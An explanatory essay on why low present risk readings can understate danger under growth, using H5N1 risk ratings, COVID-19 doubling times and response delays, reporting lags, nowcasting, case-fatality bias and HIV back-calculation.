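# Whether Present Risk Readings Understate Danger When Trends Are Rising

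## What a risk reading says and what it is asked to predict

A risk indicator is a number or rating that describes how much danger exists at a particular time, such as a count of new infections or the label "low risk". People usually consult one to find out what will happen next. Today's value is a reasonable guide to next month's if the underlying process is steady, but if the process is growing or can change suddenly, an accurate low value can come shortly before serious harm. People working in epidemic control have to decide how far a low value should reassure them, and the same question has come up in the debate about artificial intelligence.

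The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rates the danger from H5N1 bird flu in two ways and gets different answers. The virus circulates in wild birds and poultry, and since 2024 it has also spread among US dairy cows. It sometimes infects people who work with the animals.

### Two ratings for one virus

On 23 November 2026, the CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) reported 75 confirmed human infections in the United States since 2024, with three deaths, and kept the agency's rating of the current public health risk at low. Four of the infections were recent, and one of those four patients died. Oregon reported another case two days later, bringing the total for October and November to five, according to the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, which the blog Avian Flu Diary quoted in *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). Nobody has identified spread from person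 to person in the United States. In *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026), the World Health Organization rated the risk as low for the general population and low to moderate for people whose work exposes them to the virus.

The CDC's fuller assessment of 28 February 2025, *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025), explains how the agency arrives at such a rating. The CDC combines the likelihood that members of a population become infected with the impact the disease would have on them. For the general public, it judged the likelihood very low and the impact moderate, and called the overall risk low. For people in contact with potentially infected animals, it called the risk moderate to high. It had moderate confidence in both judgements.

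The second kind of rating comes from the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT), with which government experts score animal influenza viruses that do not yet circulate in people. The CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* sets out two questions. "Emergence" is the risk that a virus gains the ability to spread from person to person in a sustained way. "Public health impact" is the risk of serious consequences if it does. The experts score ten elements, such as how well the virus binds to human cells and how much immunity people already have, on a scale from 1 to 10. The CDC averages the scores for each element, multiplies each average by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

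score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

A total from 1.0 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 7.9 is moderate, and 8.0 or more is high.

In June 2024 the experts scored a virus from a human case in Texas. The CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) Virus Report* (2024) gives it 5.79 for emergence and 6.12 for impact, both moderate. Among the individual elements, transmission in animal models scored 7.00, after the virus passed through respiratory droplets to four of six ferrets. Receptor binding scored only 3.00, because the virus still attached mainly to the kind of receptor found in birds. The most recent scores appear to be those in the CDC's *Results of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* (2025), published on 2 May 2025. A virus of the type common in dairy cows scored 5.59 for emergence and 5.91 for impact, and one of the type common in wild birds scored 5.21 and 6.00, all moderate.

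"Low" and "moderate" can both be correct here. The low rating concerns the chance that the public will catch the virus in its current form, and the harm if they do. The emergence score concerns a change in the virus that has not happened, and the impact score assumes that change has occurred. Both IRAT reports state that the tool neither assesses the immediate risk to the public, which they describe as low, nor predicts future pandemics.

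That last disclaimer matters, because a moderate IRAT score can easily pass for the forecast that the low rating is not. The score has no time period attached to it and is not a probability. It also moves slowly. By the June 2024 weights, if the score for human infections rose from 4.75 to 8 and the score for receptor binding from 3 to 9, with everything else fixed, the emergence total would go from 5.79 to about 7.6 and the label would still be "moderate". (In practice other elements would probably rise as well.)

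Neither rating gives the chance of an H5N1 pandemic in the next five years. The Center for Outbreak Response Innovation (CORI) at Johns Hopkins University provides part of what is missing. CORI's *Avian Influenza A(H5)* gives a current risk level, which was low on 28 May 2026, and describes the risk to four groups of people under various future scenarios. The scenario that CORI's *HPAI A(H5) Scenario-Based US Human Health Risk Assessment* (2026) selected as the present one included no new human infections, which stopped being true in October. For pandemics in general, a short brief, *Pandemic Risk Assessment* (2026), argues that the world still lacks a systematic way to assess how their likelihood and potential impact are changing.

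### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The value an indicator shows at a given moment | "Low", the CDC's rating on 23 November 2026 |
| Level | How large the measured quantity is now | Five US human cases in October and November 2026 |
| Trend | How fast and in which direction the quantity is changing | New cases per month falling from six or seven to almost none |
| Horizon | The future period over which someone is judging danger | Five years, for a decision about a vaccine stockpile |
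| Doubling time (T) | The time a steadily growing quantity takes to double | Ten days, if daily cases go from 50 to 100 to 200 at ten-day intervals |
| Hazard rate | The chance per unit of time that a harmful event happens, given that it has not happened yet | 1 in 1,000 per month |
| Response delay (D) | The time from a reading to the moment when action taken on it has its effect | Four months, if a campaign that starts on today's figures protects people four months from now |

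Doubling time describes things that grow in proportion to their size, such as an epidemic in which each patient infects more than one other person. A quantity growing at a steady rate r doubles every 0.693/r. The hazard rate applies to events that either happen or do not, such as a virus acquiring a decisive mutation. So far, the hazard rate is the main measure that applies to H5N1 in people, because the known US cases have not infected anyone else and there is therefore no growing human epidemic.

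The probability of an event depends on the time horizon, even when nothing else changes. If a pandemic strain had a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing each month, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, the chance of one appearing would be about 1.2 percent over one year and about 5.8 percent over five. Someone planning for next month and someone planning a vaccine stockpile could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same reading.

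### The inference and its missing premises

The disputed inference is this: the reading is low now, so danger over the horizon is low. As it stands the conclusion does not follow, because the premise concerns the present and the conclusion concerns the future. It needs at least four further premises:

- the reading is current and complete;
- the process behind it is roughly stable;
- nothing is building up that the indicator does not measure;
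- if the reading does rise, there will be time to react.

The H5N1 record bears on all of them, and gives reason to doubt each to some degree.

The figures are somewhat out of date and incomplete. A Washington dairy worker tested positive on 15 October 2026, and two more cases in the same county followed. State officials had reported all three to the CDC, but the agency's dashboard did not yet include them when KSL published *Washington reports first US bird flu death of 2026* (2026) in early November. The CDC cut back its reporting schedule in July 2025 and now gives monthly figures for the number of people monitored and tested, according to its *A(H5) Bird Flu* page of 20 November 2026. Coverage also varies by state. Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs the Pandemic Center at Brown University, told KSL that the picture of H5N1 was "the murkiest it's ever been". Monitoring missed some infections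 even when it was more intensive. The CDC's February 2025 assessment cites a survey of dairy workers in Michigan and Colorado in which 7 percent of those tested had antibodies showing past infection.

The assumption of stability looks weaker still. In Washington, more than 7,000 tests on farms over two years found no trace of the virus before early October 2026. By 24 November, animals at 40 farms in two counties had tested positive, The Rio Times reported in *US Bird Flu Death Linked to Dairy Cows* (2026). Nothing suggests that the earlier negatives were mistaken. The virus had not yet reached those farms, and the negative results did not indicate that it was about to arrive.

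An unstable trend can also make a projection too pessimistic. The CDC had counted 70 human H5N1 cases by February 2025, an average of six to seven a month since April 2024, and judged the country able to detect cases and limit onward spread "at the current rate of infection". Projecting that monthly rate forward would have given about 120 more cases by the end of September 2026, but the official count rose by one. Reduced monitoring may explain some of the difference, but it would be a mistake to treat human infections as a steadily rising trend.

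A count of human cases does not show whether a virus is adapting in cattle. In discussing future risk, the CDC notes in its assessment that widespread infection in animals that live close to people gives the virus more opportunities to mutate and to exchange genes with another influenza virus. This exchange, called reassortment, can happen when one person or animal carries both viruses at once. Nuzzo raised the same worry about the Washington outbreak, which coincided with the start of the seasonal flu season. The CDC looks for such changes by sequencing viruses from people and animals. Someone who relies on the sequencing results as well as the case count therefore has a better basis for judging whether danger is building up out of sight, though sequencing can find a change only after it has occurred.

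The premise about time to react concerns the response more than the virus. Someone may accept that the danger could grow and still see no need to act yet, because they expect the authorities to notice and respond. Whether that is safe depends on how long the response takes. The CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Response*, a January 2025 page on what might change the agency's assessment, lists sustained human-to-human transmission outside a household among the signs the agency is looking for. The CDC might then buy more vaccines and treatments and start a voluntary vaccination programme, among other steps, and it expects such escalation to need additional resources. As of February 2025, no H5N1 vaccine was commercially available to the general US population, although the CDC had developed candidate vaccine viruses from which manufacturers could make one. If the sign appears only when the virus is already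 spreading between people, the useful warning time could be short.

None of this shows that the CDC itself makes the disputed inference. It says plainly in its assessments that the risk could change. But officials do make decisions with future consequences based on current readings. The CDC ended its H5N1 emergency response on 2 July 2025, and High Plains Journal's *CDC ends bird flu emergency* (2025) reports the agency's statement that there were no recent cases and that the health risk was low. That decision may well have been right, since emergency operations are costly and ordinary surveillance continued. But whether it was right still depended on the four premises, and it also made reporting less frequent.

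### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who object to a low reading may mean that the reading is wrong, that it is right but a poor guide to the future, or that the future risk is high. They often switch between these claims as they argue, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Only evidence about measurement can show that a reading is wrong. The antibody survey is a good example, since it indicates that official counts missed infections among dairy workers. It does not show that a pandemic is near, and it suggests that H5N1 is less deadly than the records imply. About half of the people with recorded infections worldwide since 1997 have died, but the CDC expects the true proportion to be lower because many infections have probably gone unreported. However, missed infections also mean more opportunities for the virus to adapt, so their net effect on future danger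 is unclear.

How well a reading predicts the future depends on how the process behaves over time. In Washington, a long run of accurate negative farm tests preceded a fast outbreak, so a clean record in one area was weak grounds for expecting the virus to stay away. This does not mean that danger was high in September, or that it is high now in other states with clean records. When an indicator carries little information about the future, learning its value should barely change an estimate based on other evidence, and that estimate could be low.

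A claim that future risk is high needs a hazard rate or a growth rate, along with a time horizon. Doubts about the present reading don't provide these, and neither do the IRAT scores, though the scores are probably the most tempting substitute. An emergence score of 5.59 does not mean a 56 percent chance of emergence. The CDC describes the tool as a way to rank viruses and set priorities for preparedness, and warns that it depends on expert judgement and on data that are often scarce. In the 2024 comparison with fifteen other viruses, the Texas strain ranked sixth for emergence and seventh for impact. These ranks may be a reason to prepare a vaccine against it before some of the others, but they are not probabilities.

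Proof of a high future risk would not make the present reading wrong either. If new laboratory results led the experts to raise the emergence score to 8, but the virus had still not spread between people, the CDC could correctly keep rating the current risk to the public as low.

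## How growth widens the gap between today's reading and later harm

If H5N1 began to spread steadily from person to person, the shorter the doubling time, the sooner an accurate count of human cases would be out of date.

### Growth during the response delay

Mathematicians call growth in proportion to current size exponential, as one of them explained in The Conversation in 2020. Suppose the reading today is X₀ and the quantity grows at a steady rate r. After a time t it will be

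X(t) = X₀ · e^(rt)

Since T = 0.693/r, this is the same as

X(t) = X₀ · 2^(t/T)

In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, Bartlett (1978) applied this formula to fossil fuel consumption. He also approximated T as 70 divided by the annual percentage growth, so consumption that rises by 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years.

During the response delay D, the quantity therefore grows by a factor of

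2^(D/T)

If cases double every four days and measures take 14 days to work, cases will double 3.5 times in the meantime, growing by a factor of about 11.3 (2^3.5). A health department that sees 100 new cases a day and acts at once will face about 1,130 a day when its measures start to work.

| D/T | Growth during the delay | A combination that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2-fold | T = 8 weeks, D = 2 weeks |
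| 1 | 2-fold | T = 2 weeks, D = 2 weeks |
| 2 | 4-fold | T = 1 week, D = 2 weeks |
| 3 | 8-fold | T = 3 days, D = 9 days |
| 3.5 | 11-fold | T = 4 days, D = 14 days |
| 5 | 32-fold | T = 3 days, D = 15 days |
| 7 | 128-fold | T = 3 days, D = 21 days |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | T = 3 days, D = 30 days |

Whether growth counts as fast depends on how quickly anyone can respond. A problem that doubles every four months and takes 14 months to address grows 11.3-fold in the meantime. Either halving the response time or doubling the doubling time would reduce that growth to 3.4-fold.

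Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, measured both quantities in the first European wave. Before governments imposed strong restrictions, confirmed cases doubled every three days on average, ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days across countries. Measures typically took at least nine days to affect case counts, because infected people took about five days to develop symptoms and, in the UK, about five more to reach hospital, where most testing took place. The UK asked people with symptoms to isolate from 13 March 2020. Daily confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for another nine days and rose about eightfold, as the formula implies for D/T = 3. Any time officials take to decide on measures adds to those nine days.

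Intensive care responds later still. On 20 March 2020, SPI-M-O, the modelling group that advised the UK government, estimated in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days and that new measures would take two to three weeks to affect admissions. If earlier measures did nothing to slow growth, cases would increase between 7-fold and 128-fold during that delay. This helps explain why the group thought it very likely that London would run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month, even if the government acted that day.

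### How much the present level matters

The growth factor does not depend on X₀, so the starting level does not change the proportion by which today's reading falls short of the later one. It does change the amount of harm. A roughly 11-fold rise turns two cases into about 23, and 2,000 cases into about 22,600. Gernot Wagner therefore slightly overstates the point when he writes "It's not levels; it's growth rates" in Bloomberg Green's *The Virus Is Teaching Everyone What Runaway Growth Really Means* (2020), where he put the growth in infections at roughly 33 percent a day.

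The level also affects how long it takes to reach a limit, but only weakly. A quantity that starts at X₀ reaches a limit K after

t = T · log₂(K/X₀)

so a reading half as high buys just one more doubling time. On 18 March 2020 England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, sent the prime minister a paper, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published in extract. It reported that Covid-19 patients occupied just over 100 of London's 800 intensive care beds. One bed in eight sounds comfortable, but it leaves only three doublings. With numbers doubling every five to six days, the paper expected the beds to be full in 15 days.

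*SAGE 17 minutes* (2020), the record of that day's meeting of the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), also gave a lower count of 62 intensive care cases in London on the previous day. Starting from 62 instead of 100 would postpone the limit by about three and a half days at a five-day doubling time. A mistake about the doubling time would have mattered more. If cases doubled every three and a half days instead of every five, they would reach the limit in ten and a half days instead of 15. Adding beds, like starting from the lower count, has a modest effect. Pellis and colleagues point out that even doubling hospital capacity would have added three days.

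### The last doubling

Steady exponential growth also means that half of all the harm so far has happened within the last doubling time. Suppose harm occurs at a rate h that has long been growing at rate r. The total to date is then h/r. One doubling time ago, h was half as large, so the total was too.

Bartlett illustrates this with grains of wheat on a chessboard, one on the first square and twice as many on each square after that. The fourth square holds 8 grains, one more than the three before it combined, and the sixth holds 32, one more than the five before it combined. Bartlett also describes bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle in an hour. The bottle is about 3 percent full five minutes before the end and half full one minute before the end.

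With a four-day doubling time, three quarters of the harm to date is less than eight days old and about 91 percent is less than 14 days old. The same arithmetic runs forwards. If action takes 14 days to work, the harm visible on the day of the decision is about 9 percent of what will have accumulated by the time the action takes effect. People who judge an epidemic by what they have seen of it are working from that 9 percent. (Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry how hard it had been in mid-March 2020, with 590 reported cases and 10 deaths, to get across what doubling would do to such numbers.)

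Italy's early case counts show the pattern in an extreme form, but they probably overstate how suddenly the epidemic itself grew. Buerkli (2020) notes in *Gradually, then suddenly* that the country went from one diagnosed case to well over 3,000 in 34 days, with only three cases in the first 21. Going from three to 3,000 in 13 days takes ten doublings, or one every 1.3 days, while Pellis and colleagues estimated a doubling time of just over three days for Italy in late February. Much of the jump probably came from Italy finding infections it had been missing.

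The last-doubling result shows that past harm is a poor measure of a process that is still growing. It cannot be used to predict whether worse is coming, because it holds at every moment of steady growth, including the final day before growth stops. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether the process is still growing.

### When the growth rate is uncertain

So far the growth rate has been a known number. In practice people have to estimate it, and the uncertainty raises the expected outcome.

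Suppose a quantity's doubling time is either three days or six, with equal probability, and the horizon is 30 days. In the fast case the quantity doubles ten times and grows 1,024-fold. In the slow case it doubles five times and grows 32-fold. The expected growth is the mean of the two, 528-fold. A forecaster who instead averages the two growth rates gets a doubling time of four days, or 7.5 doublings, and forecasts 181-fold growth, about a third of the expected value. Averaging the doubling times gives 4.5 days and an even lower forecast, about 102-fold.

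This happens because the curve bends upwards. Raising the growth rate by a given amount adds more to the outcome than lowering it by the same amount takes away, so the average of the outcomes exceeds the outcome at the average rate. This is known as Jensen's inequality. The gap widens with the length of the forecast. In the same example, the expected outcome is 1.17 times the average-rate forecast after 10 days and 16 times the forecast after 60.

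When harm is proportional to cases, 528 is the right figure for weighing costs, even though it cannot occur in this example. Someone who prepares for a 181-fold rise still has an even chance of having prepared for too much.

The assumed range of three to six days for the doubling time is plausible. Early estimates for Wuhan were six to seven days, which Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, revised to between 2.3 and 3.3 days using travel data and individual case reports. A review, *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, found 11 studies with mean estimates from 2.3 to 7.4 days, though these covered different places and periods. Over 30 days, a doubling time of 2.3 days implies growth of about 8,400-fold, while 7.4 days implies about 17-fold.

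On 18 March, the UK's SAGE still considered five to seven days a reasonable assumption for the doubling time. By 23 March, its estimate for intensive care patients was three to four days, according to *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020). Over a three-week delay, a doubling time of six days gives 11-fold growth, while three and a half days gives 64-fold. Public counts had already suggested faster growth, with reported cases rising from 590 on 12 March to 1,950 on 17 March, doubling every 2.9 days. Two counts are thin evidence, and wider testing could have inflated the second. SPI-M-O also warned that infections caught inside hospitals might be driving up the intensive care figures, which would then overstate growth in the wider population. Still, a comparison of several countries by Pellis and colleagues, which the modelling group saw on 20 March, also pointed to three days. *Government response to COVID-19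 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes* (Ireland, 2025) reports the public inquiry's later estimate that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives a more general version. He treats total growth over a period, ρ = rt, as a random quantity with an exponential distribution, in which large values quickly become rare: the chance that ρ exceeds some value y is e^(−αy), where α is a positive constant. The outcome is X = e^ρ, taking the starting size as 1. X exceeds x exactly when ρ exceeds ln x, so

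P(X > x) = e^(−α ln x) = x^(−α)

This is a power law, and extreme values of X are far more common than the well-behaved growth rate would suggest. If α is 0.5, half of all outcomes are below 4, but one in a hundred is above 10,000 and one in a thousand is above a million. Taleb writes that small errors in the rate become "explosive" in the outcome. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average of past cases never stabilizes as more are added. Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo estimated that α is well below 1 for deaths in historical pandemics.

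The mean number of deaths cannot be infinite, because the number of people is finite. A ceiling on growth can also reverse the result of the two-rate example. If growth stopped at 200-fold, the two outcomes would be 200 and 32, with a mean of 116, so the average-rate forecast of 181 would be too high. Any ceiling between 32-fold and about 330-fold has this effect. Uncertainty about the rate therefore raises the expected outcome only when the fast case can grow far enough before reaching the ceiling. It usually can when the reading is a tiny fraction of the population at risk, which is also when a low reading is most likely to reassure people.

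### Linear growth for comparison

A quantity that grows linearly adds the same amount in every period, whatever its size. If daily cases have risen in a straight line from zero to 100 over 30 days, another 14 days at that rate will bring them to about 147. Exponential growth with a four-day doubling time would take them from 100 to about 1,130 in the same 14 days. A low reading can still mislead early in a linear rise, since one case on the first day becomes 15 on the fifteenth, but the proportional increase over 14 days shrinks as the rise continues.

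Past experience is also a better guide when growth is linear. In the linear example, half of all cases fell within about the last nine of the 30 days, and that window lengthens over time, whereas under exponential growth it stays at one doubling time. Uncertainty about the slope does not change the expected outcome of linear growth. If cases are equally likely to rise by two or five a day, the mean increase over 30 days is 105, the same as for a rise of 3.5 a day.

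### When the growth rate changes

The factor 2^(D/T) is correct only if the growth rate holds throughout the delay. Bartlett gave the same warning about his fuel calculations, which he said "are not predictions of the future". If the doubling time changes, the total number of doublings is the sum of the doublings in each period. With a doubling time of four days in the first week and eight in the second, 14 days contain 2.6 doublings, and the quantity grows about 6-fold, compared with 11-fold if the doubling time had stayed at four days.

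Doubling times lengthened across China's provinces between 20 January and 9 February 2020, according to *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China*. The paper treats a longer doubling time as a sign of slower transmission, as long as reporting has not changed. Epidemics can slow because, for example, people change their behaviour or fewer people are left to infect.

However, growth can slow without ending. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model in which people move in and out of confinement to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. Growth was already slowing, but the fit gave only a 26 percent chance that the measures in force would bring a peak. The 95 percent range of forecasts ran from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth. With the middle values of the fitted parameters, the doubling time lengthens from under two days to about a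 month, and cases keep rising. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March and reached its peak around 18 April. The forecasts also diverged when the model was fitted to artificial data that contained no errors, so better counts alone would not have removed the problem.

Castro and colleagues conclude that prediction is reliable for a short period, after which the possible paths diverge very quickly. This limits the formula only partly, because the argument for acting on a trend requires growth to continue only for the length of the response delay. Two more weeks of growth from a few hundred cases is a modest assumption. If the delay is ten doubling times long, anyone making the same argument is assuming a thousandfold rise with nothing slowing it down, and has to explain why nothing would.

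## How delay and undercounting lower the reading during growth

The growth formula starts from X₀, today's true value, but nobody can observe today's infections. A published case count includes only some of the infections that happened a week or more ago. While an epidemic is growing, both the delay and the omissions make the count lower than the current number of infections, and the delay lowers it more when growth is faster.

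### From infection to published figure

Suppose someone in an early Covid-19 outbreak caught the virus on 1 March. In *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*, Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020) assumed that symptoms appeared five to six days after infection and that a hospital detected the case four to five days later. The patient would therefore feel ill around 6 March, and a hospital would detect the case around 11 March.

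The laboratory result then has to reach the national database. For norovirus in England, this usually takes one or two days from the date of the sample, and most results arrive within a week, according to Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. Publication adds more delay. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes a report for health officials dated 1 August 2025, in which the Covid-19 data ended on 27 July and the influenza data on 19 July. Altogether, surveillance trends lag true infections by days to weeks, according to *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026).

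Many infections are never counted because some people have no symptoms, some stay at home, and some test themselves and don't report the result. Ascertainment is the share of infections that are counted.

### The visible share

Let I(t) be the number of new infections on day t, a the ascertainment and d the delay from infection to publication. The figure published today counts a fraction a of the infections from d days ago:

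published count = a · I(t − d)

If infections double every T days, then I(t − d) = I(t) · 2^(−d/T). Dividing the published count by today's infections gives the visible share:

visible share = a · 2^(−d/T)

If a health department finds 20 percent of infections, each ten days after it occurs, and infections double every five days, then the cases it finds today equal 0.2 × 2^(−2) = 0.05 of today's new infections, or one in twenty. For example, if 2,000 people become infected today, 500 became infected ten days ago, and the department finds 100 of those 500 today. Under steady growth, the total number of cases found so far is also one-twentieth of all infections so far.

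| Course of the epidemic | Visible share (a = 20%, d = 10 days) | Infections today per published case |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 days | 2% | 50 |
| Doubling every 5 days | 5% | 20 |
| Doubling every 10 days | 10% | 10 |
| Steady | 20% | 5 |
| Halving every 10 days | 40% | 2.5 |

If a and d stay constant, published cases double every five days, just as infections do, so they give the correct doubling time even though the count is too low by a factor of 20. The error in forecasts is also limited. If someone treats the published 100 as the true number, their predicted date for infections to reach a given level will be 4.3 doublings, or about 22 days, too late.

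The hidden growth is not always separate from growth during the response delay, 2^(D/T). If infections stopped growing tonight, published cases would still climb from 100 to 400 over the next ten days as past infections were reported. Pellis and colleagues measured a delay of nine days or more before restrictions affected case counts. That delay already includes the wait for infections to be reported, so adding the wait again would count the same growth twice.

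The formula somewhat exaggerates the shortfall because it treats every case as equally delayed. Some reports arrive quickly, and these come from recent days, when there were more infections. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2009) derives the general factor for the delay between illness and death, and the same mathematics applies to any delay. If delays follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the factor 2^(−d/T) becomes 1/(1 + rm). In the example, a mean delay of ten days then leaves 8 percent of current infections visible, compared with 5 percent for a fixed delay.

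### Why the latest days look low

Health agencies often chart cases by the date of the test or of the first symptoms. The most recent days are incomplete because some reports have not arrived yet.

Suppose 40 percent of cases reach the database on the same day, 30 percent one day later, 20 percent two days later and 10 percent three days later. Over four days, true daily cases rise by 20 percent a day, from 100 to 120, 144 and 173. At the end of the fourth day, the database holds 100, 108, 101 and 69 of them. Cases therefore appear to have peaked on the second day, although they are doubling in less than four days.

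Statisticians correct for this by nowcasting, which means estimating the present from incomplete reports. Johnson and colleagues adapted a method that insurers use for claims. Their software arranges past counts in a table, with a row for each date on which cases occurred and a column for each length of delay. The bottom right corner is empty because those reports haven't arrived yet. Older rows show what proportion of cases is usually reported after each delay. If four cases have been reported for today and 40 percent are normally reported on the first day, the estimate for today is 4/0.40 = 10. The software then makes the same kind of estimate for past dates, compares the results with the final counts, and uses the errors to set a range around the new estimate.

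Johnson and colleagues tested the method on German Covid-19 hospital admissions from November 2021 to April 2022. The final figure fell inside the 95 percent range 96 percent of the time and inside the 50 percent range 55 percent of the time, so the ranges were reliable but slightly wide. On English norovirus cases from the winter of 2023–24, the 90 percent ranges contained 90 percent of final counts. Repeating the previous week's figures produced errors 2.3 times as large. A more elaborate model that allowed for weekday patterns cut the errors by about a third.

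These are good results for retrospective tests, but they depend on reporting delays staying about the same. On 14 January 2024, every norovirus model gave an estimate well below the final count, apparently because unusually few reports had arrived for the latest two days. Reports for German children under five, by contrast, arrived faster than the national average, and applying the national delays to them more than doubled the error, mostly by overestimating. *An application of nowcasting methods*, an earlier study of the norovirus data, also found that accuracy depended on consistent reporting, though using partial data still worked better than discarding it and forecasting the missing days.

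Some reporting systems take much longer to complete their counts. *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends* reports that Brazil's first weekly dengue counts are far too low and that the authorities revise them for up to about ten weeks. Late entries in a database of armed conflict can also distort conclusions about recent changes in violence, according to *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026).

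A nowcast estimates only the reports that are still to come. In the one-in-twenty example, a perfect nowcast would correct for the delay between test and publication, but not for the delay before the test or for the 80 percent of infections that are never recorded.

### Deaths divided by cases

Delay also makes a growing epidemic look less deadly than it is. The crude fatality ratio divides deaths to date by cases to date, but many of the cases are recent, and some of those patients will die later. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* puts the time from first symptoms to the final outcome of a Covid-19 case at two to three weeks.

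If each death enters the record d days after the case did, today's deaths come from the cases known d days ago. Since then the number of cases has grown by 2^(d/T), so

true fatality = crude fatality × 2^(d/T)

*Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a three-week delay and a two-week doubling time. The correction factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so a disease that kills 10 percent of its patients appears to kill 3.5 percent. Dividing today's deaths by the number of cases three weeks ago makes the same correction without an estimate of the doubling time.

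Nishiura and colleagues checked their version of the correction, which allows for varying delays, against the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. Using data up to 27 March, they estimated fatality among confirmed cases at 18.1 percent, with a 95 percent range of 10.5 to 28.1. By the end of the outbreak, 302 of 1,755 patients had died, or 17.2 percent. The estimate was close, but the researchers made it in retrospect and assumed an average of 35.9 days from symptoms to death. The same method overestimated fatality in the outbreak's first days.

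The correction is much less certain when there are few deaths. On 1 May 2009, the United States had two deaths among 399 confirmed cases of H1N1 influenza, a crude ratio of 0.5 percent. The corrected ratio was 1.23 percent, with a range of 0.21 to 3.76 percent. Ge and Sun (2020), in *Estimation of Coronavirus Disease Case-Fatality Risk in Real Time*, simulated three ways of calculating fatality for Covid-19 and found that all of them were biased early in the epidemic.

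Undercounting can also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Severe cases are more likely to be recorded than mild ones, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is, as analysts suspected during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Correcting only for delay can therefore move an estimate further from the truth. Lipsitch and colleagues note that correcting for missing mild cases requires other data, such as antibody surveys.

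### Working back from later outcomes

Deaths are usually easier to find than infections, and the visible-share formula can be turned round to use them. *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections From the Reported Number* divides deaths by the proportion of infections that are fatal, p, which gives the number of people infected S days ago, where S is the time from infection to death. Growth since then supplies the rest:

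infections to date = (deaths / p) · 2^(S/T)

The UK's total in mid-March 2020 was ten deaths. If we assume for illustration that 1 percent of infections are fatal after 20 days, ten deaths imply 16,000 infections with a five-day doubling time and about 100,000 with a three-day doubling time. Under these assumptions, the epidemic could not have been small, but its size was very uncertain.

For AIDS the delay was about ten years, and growth was far from steady over such a long period. Ron Brookmeyer, Mitchell Gail and their colleagues developed a more general method in the 1980s, for which *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* credits Brookmeyer and colleagues. Let f(u) be the chance that an infected person receives an AIDS diagnosis u years after infection. The diagnoses in year t are then the sum of contributions from all earlier years:

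A(t) = Σ I(s) · f(t − s), summed over all years s up to t

Doctors report A(t), and studies of patients whose infection date is known can supply f. Back-calculation means finding the infection history I(s) that best accounts for the diagnoses.

By mid-1986 the CDC had received reports of 21,000 AIDS cases. *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States*, a later CDC workshop report by Karon and Dondero, used back-calculation to estimate that about 750,000 Americans had been living with HIV at the beginning of that year, roughly 36 for every reported case. Brookmeyer estimated that in July 1987, 987,000 adults were infected but had not yet developed AIDS.

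Other analysts' back-calculated estimates ranged from 420,000 to 1.65 million infections in 1987, and from 650,000 to 1.4 million at the 1989 workshop. The estimates depended heavily on f, and most of the analyses that the CDC compared used a median of about ten years for it. By 1987, new treatment was also delaying the onset of AIDS, which could make a slowdown in diagnoses look like a slowdown in infections. Blood surveys, an independent check, suggested between 800,000 and 1.2 million infections, which makes it hard to dismiss the hidden epidemic as a product of the model.

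Back-calculation cannot detect recent infections. Few people developed AIDS within two years of infection, so a surge in 1988 would have added almost nothing to the diagnoses available to the workshop. Karon and Dondero considered estimates of new infections less reliable for the latest two or three years than for earlier ones, yet recent infections matter most for judging whether an epidemic is still growing.

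### Estimating Wuhan from its travellers

By 16 January 2020, Chinese authorities had confirmed 41 cases of the new coronavirus in Wuhan. Thailand and Japan had found three more among travellers from the city. Imai and colleagues, at Imperial College London, reasoned that three exported cases were too many for an outbreak of 41.

Their calculation needs only a few numbers. About 3,301 international passengers left Wuhan's airport each day, from a catchment population of 19 million, so the chance that a given resident flew abroad on a given day was about 1 in 5,800. A case had ten days between infection and detection in which to travel. The chance that any one case would turn up abroad was therefore

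p = (3,301 / 19,000,000) × 10 ≈ 0.0017

or about 1 in 576. Three such cases imply roughly 3 × 576, or about 1,700. The published estimate, which Imai and colleagues derived with a slightly different statistical method, was 1,723 cases with symptoms by 12 January, with a 95 percent range from 427 to 4,471. On the central figure, the authorities had confirmed about one case in 42.

The range is wide because there were only three observations, but the conclusion did not depend on the central figure. The estimate fell to 996 with a catchment of 11 million people, and to 1,149 with only two exported cases. Even the low end of the range for the two-case estimate, 190, was more than four times the 44 cases then known worldwide.

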